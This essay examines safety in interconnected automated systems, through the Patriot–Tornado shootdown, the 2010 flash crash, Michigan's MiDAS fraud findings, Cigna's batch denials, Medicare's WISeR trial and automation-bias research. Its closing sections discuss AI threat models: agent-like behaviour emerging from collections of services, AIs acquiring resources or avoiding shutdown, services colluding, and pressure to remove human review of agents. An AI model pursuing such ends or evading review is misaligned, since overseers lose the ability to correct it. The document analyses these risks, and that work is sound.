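The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs one of these losses. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado with a crew of two was descending toward its base in Kuwait. The Patriot software classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria, and the Patriot battery's crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them.

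The battery then sent the aircraft an electronic identification request. Friendly aircraft reply with a code, but the Tornado did not, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not have shown. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The software counted the lack of a reply toward classifying the object as hostile, and a claimant's silence had a similar effect in the benefits office.

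The battery could have learned more from other units, but its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, so its crew had no wide view of the airspace. The inquiry thought a better view would have made the crew more likely to recognize the Tornado as friendly, even without the code. It also thought poor communications might have made the missing codes harder to get.

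The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had focused on reacting quickly, firing early and trusting the system rather than on spotting false alarms. They followed the rules of engagement and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

People therefore decided to fire, and they could have chosen not to. But they had little information besides the classification they needed to check, so their decision was not reviewed.

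In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a thesis supervised by Leveson, McCarthy (2013) emphasizes that the battery relied on one source of identification, which failed. Maier describes air defense networks as having many fallback modes, down to a gunner working alone with binoculars. This battery could still track targets and fire without the network, so it kept its operational independence in Maier's sense, but it had lost most of its ability to identify what it was firing at. To judge safety, engineers need to ask whether a part can still do its job when detached and also whether its operators can still recognize a mistake.

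The Defense Science Board found wider problems. The Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. In this war, the coalition made about 41,000 flights in 30 days and Patriots had only nine engagements with enemy missiles, or more than 4,000 friendly flights per engagement. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if the software mistook an aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, two million observations would produce two mistakes on average.

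The board also reported that the encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Divided responsibility may be part of the explanation, although the board did not suggest this. The equipment in the aircraft and in the batteries had to work together but belonged to different forces. The British inquiry found a similar gap in planning, where the procedures for returning aircraft did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries or the likely paths of their missiles.

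The Tornado was in danger because the Patriot kept its authority to fire while relying on connections that were missing or broken. Better connections might have saved the aircraft, so it would be wrong to blame its loss on too much integration. The board recommended better sharing of information between air defense systems and more oversight and control by the Patriot's operators.

### The stock-market crash of May 6, 2010

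On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share and futures prices plunged and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and released their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote those findings at length in *The Flash Crash* and add their own analysis of the trading records.

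At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

This rule makes sense if high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders' programs pass the same contracts back and forth. If volume doubles from 50,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, the selling program raises its sales from 4,500 to 9,000 a minute, even when nobody wants to hold more contracts.

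Some of the buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often and keep few contracts for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund meant to sell. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or index funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45:28, the fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

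As prices collapsed, the purchases and sales of the most active high-frequency traders were related to price movements in the same way as on the three previous days. Someone monitoring only one of their trading programs might have noticed nothing wrong. Testifying to the US Senate that month on behalf of CME, the Chicago exchange where E-minis trade, Duffy (2010) stated that its markets "functioned properly". This may well be true of the exchange's systems, but it doesn't mean that the wider market worked properly.

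At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, as it was designed to do when a cascade of automatic orders would move the price more than six index points in either direction. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could occur. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, as it did at the start of each day. Prices stabilized and soon began to recover.

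According to the official findings, excerpted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), such a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, goes further and credits the pause with leading to the rally, though it was judging its own safeguard. Five seconds is too short for people to review much. The pause probably worked mainly by loosening the coupling between programs. During the pause, the programs had no new trades to react to, and buy orders could accumulate.

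One event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause, but trading in individual shares suggests they might have. Those shares had no equivalent pause across all exchanges, and they continued to trade at extreme prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. In the worst cases, orders were filled against "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices such as a penny. Market makers posted these to meet their duty to quote prices continuously, and the exchanges' software treated them like any other offer, which was an interface failure. Regulators responded to the day's events with a trial of pauses that stopped trading in a security on every US exchange at once.

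Researchers still dispute the fund's role. Kirilenko and colleagues note that the market data company Nanex argued that the fund never submitted orders designed to trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen studied the fund's trading and found that about half its orders were designed to do so. The disagreement affects how much of the selling pressure to attribute to one program.

The traders formed something close to a virtual system of systems, with no common purpose and nobody in charge of all their programs. A trader could leave by canceling its orders, but each buyer who left worsened the shortage of buyers for everyone else. The exchange controlled the interface, so it could stop all of them without knowing how any of their programs worked. Maier had argued that designers of a system of systems have the most influence at its interfaces, and that the greatest dangers are also there.

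### Leveson's objection and the problem of ownership

Leveson thinks "system of systems" is an unnecessary category. She writes that such systems are "no different than any other system", because every system is an abstraction and an observer can draw its boundary wherever it is useful. One observer may study a missile battery, while another studies the whole air defense network. Most systems are made of parts that people could also call systems, and many of those parts existed before the larger system did. Leveson agrees that engineers need better methods for complex systems, but she sees no need for special concepts for systems of systems.

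Studies that used her own method support her view. McCarthy used it to analyze the loss of the Tornado, covering the aircraft, the battery and their separate chains of command. Kobetski and Axelsson used it on a platoon of two trucks and identified 34 ways in which a control action, or the lack of one, could be unsafe. They found the method promising but thought it needed more work on conflicts between different owners' goals.

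The best reply to Leveson is that it may be nobody's job to carry out the analysis. An observer can draw a boundary around the benefits office, the tax authority and the housing department, but this doesn't give anyone the right or duty to inspect all three. Kobetski and Axelsson point out that it is often unclear who should verify safety requirements that several owners share. Organizations usually rely on training and leadership to prevent human mistakes, but this works only if someone is in charge. German and colleagues list ownership of risk among the main problems and argue that adding up separate safety arguments for the components does not solve it.

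Official investigators analyzed the divided systems in the Tornado case and the 2010 crash with evidence from several parties, and they began only after the harm had occurred. The British inquiry had witness statements from both countries' forces, and the regulators had confidential records of individual trading accounts. The owner of a single constituent system rarely has that kind of access in advance, and the banks that use SCHUFA's scores generally don't have it.

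Leveson could answer that her approach already covers this. She counts regulators, courts and insurers as parts of a system's safety controls, so a thorough analysis would show where nobody was responsible for a hazard. That seems right, and it makes the disagreement largely about terminology. Still, Maier's criteria are a useful warning not to assume that somebody is responsible without checking. A proposal presented at a meeting of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE, 2016) would weaken that warning, because it would define a system of systems by the coupling of its parts and make their independence secondary.

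Safety research on these systems has made more progress in naming problems than in solving them. In *Safety in systems-of-systems*, Harvey and Stanton (2014) identified ten key challenges by analyzing the academic literature that defines "system of systems", starting from its 75 most frequent words. They illustrated the challenges with a missile simulation exercise involving a Hawk jet. The challenges reflect what researchers consider important, but the method doesn't measure how often each problem causes accidents. Cavalcante and colleagues reviewed 57 papers from a workshop series that ran from 2013 to 2023. They note that mainstream software engineering still deals mainly with single systems, whose parts are known when engineers design them. If several city councils pool their drones to monitor a flood, the designers may not know beforehand which drones will take part.

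Testing is another unsolved problem. SEBoK explains that owners update their systems on different schedules, and that there may be no money or authority to test the whole. Engineers often have to rely on modeling or on data from actual operation, so some failures will first appear once people are using the system.

In *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking*, Axelsson and Kobetski propose that each owner remain responsible for the risks its system poses when it works alone. A joint analysis would look only for losses that result from being part of the whole, and would turn them into requirements for each constituent system. Engineers would repeat the analysis as the parts changed. The model behind this proposal includes an organization responsible for the whole, in addition to the separate owners. But according to SEBoK, engineers increasingly recognize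 that most systems of systems are collaborative or virtual. In a collaborative system, such an organization could not force the owners to meet the requirements, and in a virtual one it would not exist.

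## How well people review inside automated chains

Mismatched interfaces and dangerous combinations would do less harm if a competent person checked each result before it took effect. According to premise 4 of the safety argument, this happens because a person stands between output and consequence. The premise is false for any chain without such a person, and it offers little reassurance if the person approves the machine's mistakes.

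### Automation bias

People who rely on automation tend to make errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice despite having evidence against it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), which reviews research from medicine and aviation with nuclear regulators in mind, reports that experts make both kinds of error, though generally less often than novices, and so do people who know that the system is imperfect. In one series of cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false alert after saying they would not.

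A high volume of mostly correct results discourages checking. A caseworker who reviews 200 letters a day from a system that is 99% accurate will find nothing wrong with about 198 of them, and may well conclude that checking is a waste of time. Stein calls this learned carelessness. A more accurate tool can therefore make reviewers less careful, although the number of uncaught errors may still fall. Suppose a tool's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and its reviewers, now more trusting, catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. The share of cases with an uncaught error falls from 2% to 0.8%, but the reviewers now catch errors in only 0.2% of cases, down from 3%.

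People under time pressure tend to take shortcuts. Even reviewers with months to spend on a long technical document may get used to trusting the tool's summary and lose the skill to review without it.

Once a tool has named the likely problem, reviewers tend to search less widely for other explanations. In the invented benefits office, a caseworker who sees "possible overpayment, score 81" on the screen is likely to look for an overpayment rather than a travel allowance.

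In experiments that Stein cites, people who felt personally accountable for the outcome made fewer errors of both kinds, but merely following a procedure did not have the same effect. Teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Adding a second reviewer may therefore help less than a manager expects, since each reviewer can assume the other checked.

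### Experiments on checking

Much of the controlled research has studied doctors. In a randomized study across 13 US states, clinicians diagnosed short case descriptions with help from an AI model. An accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When clinicians also saw explanations of the biased model's reasoning, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

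By a rough calculation from these figures, the clinicians would do worse with the AI than without it once between a fifth and a third of its advice was biased, assuming the effects simply average out. Many tools give biased advice less often than that, so they can help on average and still cause mistakes that their users would not have made alone.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training solves the problem. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, and gave them six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment.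 They would probably have scored much lower if they had copied all the advice, since half their cases contained errors, so they caught some of the errors but not enough to match the others.

How much work it takes to reject a suggestion also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a data-labeling task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag errors. This supports the concern that an office will approve too much if rejecting takes longer than approving.

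Human judgment and machine advice can also work well together. In a 2025 trial that Stein cites, 50 American doctors assessed a patient with chest pain, then could revise their answers with help from the language model GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one patient group and from 63% to 80% in the other. Answering before they saw the model's advice may have kept the doctors from simply adopting it, but the trial did not isolate that effect. It also did not test whether doctors catch a machine's errors.

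### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. The system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan put it. It followed fixed rules that programmers had arranged in "logic trees":

1. The software compared the wages that employers reported with the benefits that people had claimed.
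2. If the two seemed to conflict, it automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. The claimant had 10 days to reply electronically or 14 days on paper.
4. If no reply arrived in time, the software made a finding of fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).
5. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty, which could be four times the overpayment.

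With the maximum penalty, someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 would owe $10,000.

Staff could do any stage themselves except generating the questionnaire, but the chain could also run from the first mismatch to the fraud finding without them. Like the benefits office, Michigan treated a failure to reply as an answer, but it went further by inferring that people had been dishonest, whereas the office only stopped a payment.

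Many of the mismatches came from an interface failure. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her about $460 in every week, so she appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed, even though her employer's figure and her claim are both correct.

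The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. It then reviewed 62,784 findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results separately for findings made by the computer alone and those that staff had also handled:

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
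|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

News reports often give a reversal rate of 93% for the automatic findings. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the same effort, when the agency reversed 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The later figure of 85% covers many more cases.

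Both error rates are for findings of fraud, not of overpayment. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. An honest mistake and a lie can produce the same mismatch in wage records, so the software had little basis for telling them apart.

Appeals corrected only a small share of the errors, resolving 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total. The process was also slow. A state audit found that the backlog of all benefit appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015 (FOX 17, 2016). A later audit found that the agency needed to explain more clearly to people why it had accused them, according to FOX 17, and unclear explanations make accusations harder to contest.

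### What Michigan's investigators missed

The agency reversed far fewer of the findings that investigators had handled, which suggests that human involvement helped. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even when an investigator was involved, the agency reversed 44% of the findings on review.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains why, based on the first 14,454 of these cases. The agency had reversed 47.5% of them by then, and 72% of those reversals involved wages averaged over a quarter. The US Department of Labor had since disallowed such averaging as proof that someone worked in a particular week. The agency reversed only about 13% of the reviewed findings for other reasons.

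Averaging was the agency's own practice, so an investigator who followed it carefully would reach the same wrong conclusion as the software. Inattention was therefore probably not the investigators' main problem, and their check added little. A weekly breakdown from the employer would have exposed the mistake, but the agency says these were often difficult to get. In another 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new, so reaching claimants by phone before the finding could have prevented some of the errors.

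The case also shows that it can be hard to tell afterward whether anyone reviewed a decision. According to the district court, the system recorded human involvement only if a staff member edited the file, so an investigator who read the whole file and agreed with the computer's result left the same record as one who never opened the file.

In February 2017, Michigan settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the reforms it had made since ending automatic fraud findings, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In 2019, an appeals court allowed due process claims to proceed in a separate federal case against agency employees and contractors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

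A third case, *Bauserman*, went through the state courts. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in it that people can usually sue the state for damages if its officers violate their rights under the state constitution, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. The state agreed to settle that October. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings ended. The settlement covers about 3,000 people, while the agency's review concerned nearly 50,000. According to the State of Michigan (2022), an earlier court decision had reduced the number who were eligible.

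### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A chain can include a qualified reviewer at the right point and still provide almost no review. In 2023 Rucker, Miller and Armstrong described such a system at the American health insurer Cigna in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation by the news organizations The Capitol Forum and ProPublica. Software called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the treatment acceptable. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

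The reporters learned from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one doctor. Deciding how much time to allow for review therefore also meant deciding how much to spend on it. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal such a denial.

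Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that helped it pay doctors faster for routine, low-cost procedures. It also pointed out that the checks came after treatment, so they did not prevent anyone from receiving care. This does distinguish PxDx from a system of advance approval, although a patient may still have to pay the bill.

Whether a test was medically necessary can depend on symptoms that the diagnosis code leaves out, and a doctor who knows only that the codes don't match can't have considered them. The company could also argue that its doctors had reviewed the list of diagnoses, and that applying a list takes no judgment. That would be a good defense if nothing in a patient's file could change the answer, as with a fixed savings limit for a benefit.

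Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed.

### Medicare's trial of AI prior authorization

CMS's WISeR trial began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Doctors can ask for approval in advance or have their claims checked after treatment but before payment. Federal officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous", according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

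Private companies use AI and other software to evaluate the requests. Clinicians must decide on any refusal, and CMS says they use "standardized, transparent and evidence-based procedures", in a statement quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026).

The companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The contractors that normally process Medicare claims are instead reimbursed for the cost of their reviews. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes two safeguards: a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, and CMS pays less to companies with poor quality scores.

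The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the program and published about 1,000 pages that September. According to EFF, a low quality score reduces a company's payment by 5% to 10%. A company that lost the full 10% could make up the loss by increasing its unappealed refusals by about 11%, if the additional refusals were worth as much on average as the others. The financial penalty for poor work is therefore small compared with what a company can earn from refusals, though this doesn't show that any clinician refused a request for profit.

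The September records also show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. As with the banks that use SCHUFA's scores, the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the review was careless.

About a month before the launch, the Ohio company Innovaccer told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. CMS guarantees clinician review only for refusals, so this plan did not break that guarantee. But until the software was ready, neither a person nor a machine would have really checked the requests.

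*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes over 800 more pages that EFF released on October 27. The pages include letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three days. It told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete letters, and that Virtix's pattern of refusals raised questions about whether the company was following the program's guidance.

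Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter, in Arizona, said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. CMS later required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour deadline, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). Hanson observes that the letters show regulators doing their job and don't establish that patients lost necessary care.

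A rule that a clinician must sign every refusal does nothing for patients whose requests are still waiting for a decision. One request went unanswered for 83 days. No clinician had refused it, but during that time the patient was in much the same position as if one had. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that had once taken about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved.

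The best evidence that clinicians in the program change outcomes comes from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests there are approved on first submission, rising to 84% after review by physicians at the company Cohere Health. If their review explains the whole increase, the physicians approved 58% of the requests that had not passed at first. Some of the increase may instead come from doctors sending in missing documents. The result is encouraging about the physicians but less so about the first stage, which held up many requests that deserved approval. CMS's Abe Sutton, who directs the center running the trial, said he expected the program to differ somewhat at first from private Medicare plans, which at least partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024.

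EFF's main remaining concerns include whether the reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software. CMS could address them by publishing how long clinicians spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software's recommendation. In May 2026 Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the document launching the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies. When a company holds that authority, the value of a clinician's sign-off depends on the working conditions the company provides.

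### Approving the actions of coding agents

Software developers face a similar problem with coding agents, which write and run programs. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, normally asks the user for permission before it changes a file or runs a command that could have side effects. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

Most of the requests may be fine, so a 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people check them badly. But someone who has approved dozens of requests in an hour has good reason to stop reading them, and Anthropic treats this fatigue as a safety problem.

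Users can also let the agent proceed without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

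In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for signs of trouble. This may be a better use of their attention, but most of the agent's actions then take effect before anyone has examined them. That is reasonable for an edit that a programmer can undo in seconds but not for deleting a customer database, and the same setting may permit both.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

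Cigna's doctors and the Medicare clinicians illustrate a concern that Ben Green raised in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms, and argued that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do what the policies ask. The policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human in charge. Vendors and senior officials also escape blame if it falls on the employee who clicked "approve".

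The second criticism is more serious. If the promise of review persuades a legislature to permit a system it would otherwise have rejected, the policy can do more harm than having no system, even if weak review catches a few errors at little cost. This is difficult to test because nobody can observe what the legislature would have done without the promise.

There are good reasons to keep human review. Michigan's investigators were probably better than the software alone, and physicians in Texas seem to have approved many requests that had stalled. A legal requirement for review also gives people something to enforce. Patients can sue an insurer for failing to provide the medical review it promised, and their case would be weaker if it had never promised any.

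Green doesn't propose removing people from these decisions either. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to justify using one and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. Supporters of well-designed review could accept most of this. The main disagreement is over the burden of proof, since many current policies presume that a human reviewer is effective and Green would require the agency to demonstrate it.

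The evidence supports Green on the burden of proof, but it also suggests what agencies could try. The strongest evidence is for giving reviewers information that does not come from the tool or depend on its assumptions. Michigan's investigators, for example, needed weekly wages, and more time with the quarterly average would not have helped them. Experiments also support making individuals answerable for outcomes and keeping rejection as easy as approval. In aviation, training works better when it exposes people to deliberate automation failures than when it only warns them that failures are possible.

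Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the machine's is promising but less well tested. The DWP does something similar by hiding the risk rating from its employees. Explaining the machine's reasoning has weaker support, since explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Reviewers clearly need more than 1.2 seconds, which is too short to read a file, but no study here establishes how much time is enough. An agency can find out for its own reviewers by measuring how many planted errors they catch at different workloads.

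## Whether bounded services can add up to an agent

Weak review matters more if a chain can do things that nobody planned. Some AI safety researchers worry that a large collection of bounded systems could come to behave like a single agent. That worry combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim about a collection | What would show it |
|---|---|
| It acts without review | Outcomes become fixed before any person has examined them |
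| It has general ability | It can do most kinds of work that people do, including unfamiliar kinds |
| It pursues goals of its own | It keeps steering toward a result nobody chose, and finds another route when people block one |

Software needs neither general ability nor goals to act without review. Michigan's fraud software had neither, yet it accused tens of thousands of people without any staff involvement. When the agency switched off the automatic findings, the software did nothing to prevent it. A chatbot, by contrast, may be able to discuss almost any subject while its user makes every decision.

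So a benefits system can make thousands of unreviewed decisions even if it is nowhere near general intelligence and has no aims of its own.

### Drexler's collection of services

Drexler made the most detailed case that general ability doesn't require a general agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, each service performs a bounded task for a client, such as translating a document or designing a part, and its developers can limit the time, information and computing power it uses. The collection of services is comprehensive because some of them develop new ones.

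Suppose a hospital wants software to schedule its operating rooms, and nothing suitable exists. One service interprets the request and asks the hospital questions. Another proposes designs, others build and test the software, and another monitors it in use. The collection has gained a new ability, but no component has rewritten itself or needed to understand the whole project. In Drexler's model, general intelligence is the collection's capacity to develop whatever ability is needed.

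Customers can still order an agent. If the hospital wants software that books the rooms itself, the development services can build it. Agents are then one product among many, and progress in AI doesn't depend on them.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of Drexler's report compares bounded services with physical technology. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one body, while engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

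### Why Drexler expected services to be safer

Drexler argues that whether an AI has reasons to gather money and computing power and to avoid being switched off depends on its goal. He is replying to a common argument that advanced AI is dangerous because almost any ambitious goal gives an agent those reasons. A translation service that must deliver a page within two seconds gains nothing from a plan to acquire a data center next year. If its designers also penalize resource use and side effects, then optimizing it harder should make it use fewer resources rather than become more ambitious.

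Drexler accepts that neural networks may remain opaque, but argues that engineers can control what information goes into a service and what it can do with its output. They can also make services check one another, with some competing to propose solutions and others competing to find the flaws. If the services had different information and no memory of earlier encounters, a conspiracy among them would be hard to establish and easy to break.

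A collection of goal-seeking services also doesn't necessarily have a goal of its own. Suppose three services vote on plans A, B and C. One ranks them ABC, another BCA, and the third CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group's preferences are inconsistent even though each service's are consistent. This shows only that a group doesn't automatically have a shared goal. Three copies of one model might rank the plans identically, which would make the group's preferences consistent.

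Drexler's report has a section on the "ample risks" that remain. Criminals could use the services, and so could anyone trying to build a dangerous agent. He also wants more study of how to avoid agent-like behavior that emerges from the collection of services. He describes "tropisms", by analogy with a plant that grows toward light without wanting to. If customers and investors keep giving more computing power to the services that attract them, the collection will tend to expand, even though no service aims at expansion. Drexler denies that this amounts to an agent with a will. But if a regulator closed one service and its customers moved to another, an outside observer might find it hard to tell the collection from such an agent.

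None of these safeguards requires a person to review each decision, though bounded goals may make unreviewed action less dangerous. Drexler distinguishes people who participate in every step from people who guide or monitor the work, and argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the fast inner loop of AI research. He acknowledges that applications that act on the world raise different concerns.

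### The pressure to remove people

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. Part of the argument is economic and relies on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster.

Suppose software prepares a decision in nine minutes and a person checks it in one, so the check takes 10% of the total time. If engineers make the software ten times faster, the process takes 1.9 minutes and the check takes 53% of it. No reviewed decision can take less than a minute, however fast the software becomes. The organization therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the software improves, even if the reviewer is as useful as before.

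Branwen adds that people may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, people at first contributed a great deal by choosing among the moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess is a favorable case for automation because everyone agrees who won, whereas a benefits office has no comparable way to measure whether its caseworkers are still helping.

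Branwen also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to study, which experiment to run next or when to stop calculating can learn more from the same resources. An agent could also choose only to give advice, so in principle the best agent should be at least as good as the best adviser. This holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and it ignores the harm an agent may do while it learns.

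Drexler can accept much of this. His services may include trained agents, and a service that decides which part of an image to examine is still doing a bounded job. He disputes that agency within a task leads to agents with broad responsibilities. He thinks competition gives organizations little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, and that human oversight of design work adds value. Alexander, who is otherwise sympathetic, doesn't understand why Drexler thinks there would be no pressure to build the more effective agents.

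The evidence so far favors Branwen on the direction of the pressure. AI companies are deliberately building agents because their users want them, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion website to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Compared with new users, experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent also more often let it proceed without asking. This pressure toward unreviewed action would exist even if no system ever developed a goal of its own.

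A tool can affect the world without becoming an agent. Branwen points out that navigation apps only suggest routes, but so many drivers follow the suggestions that traffic changes. Each driver is free to ignore the advice, and nobody reviews the combined effect on a residential street.

### How finely people can divide the work

Drexler's safety argument is weaker if services have to be large. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson compares the question of how large they will be with an old question about how large companies grow. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or when a contract with a supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms are usually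 more efficient.

By analogy, services should stay separate unless there is a particular reason to combine them. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics too readily assume that the history of business and software won't apply to AI. Large software systems have always had a lot of internal structure, and he expects future AI systems to have even more.

Richard Ngo discussed Drexler's model with him several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), and remained skeptical of many of its conclusions. In passages that Robin Hanson quotes, Ngo argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. In his view, many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and designers who insist on modules and interfaces that people can understand will give up performance. He also argues that if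 many services need similar abilities, merging them will probably be more efficient.

Hanson also quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected that services would come first but that unified agents would later outperform them at most tasks. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained to do a whole job at once had already outperformed systems that engineers assembled from designed parts.

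Drexler replies that real work is already structured as distinct tasks. An engineering project, for example, divides into proposing designs, analyzing them, estimating costs and consulting the client. Combining these tasks in one opaque system would leave that structure in place but make it harder to see. He therefore expects practical systems to favor dividing work fairly finely.

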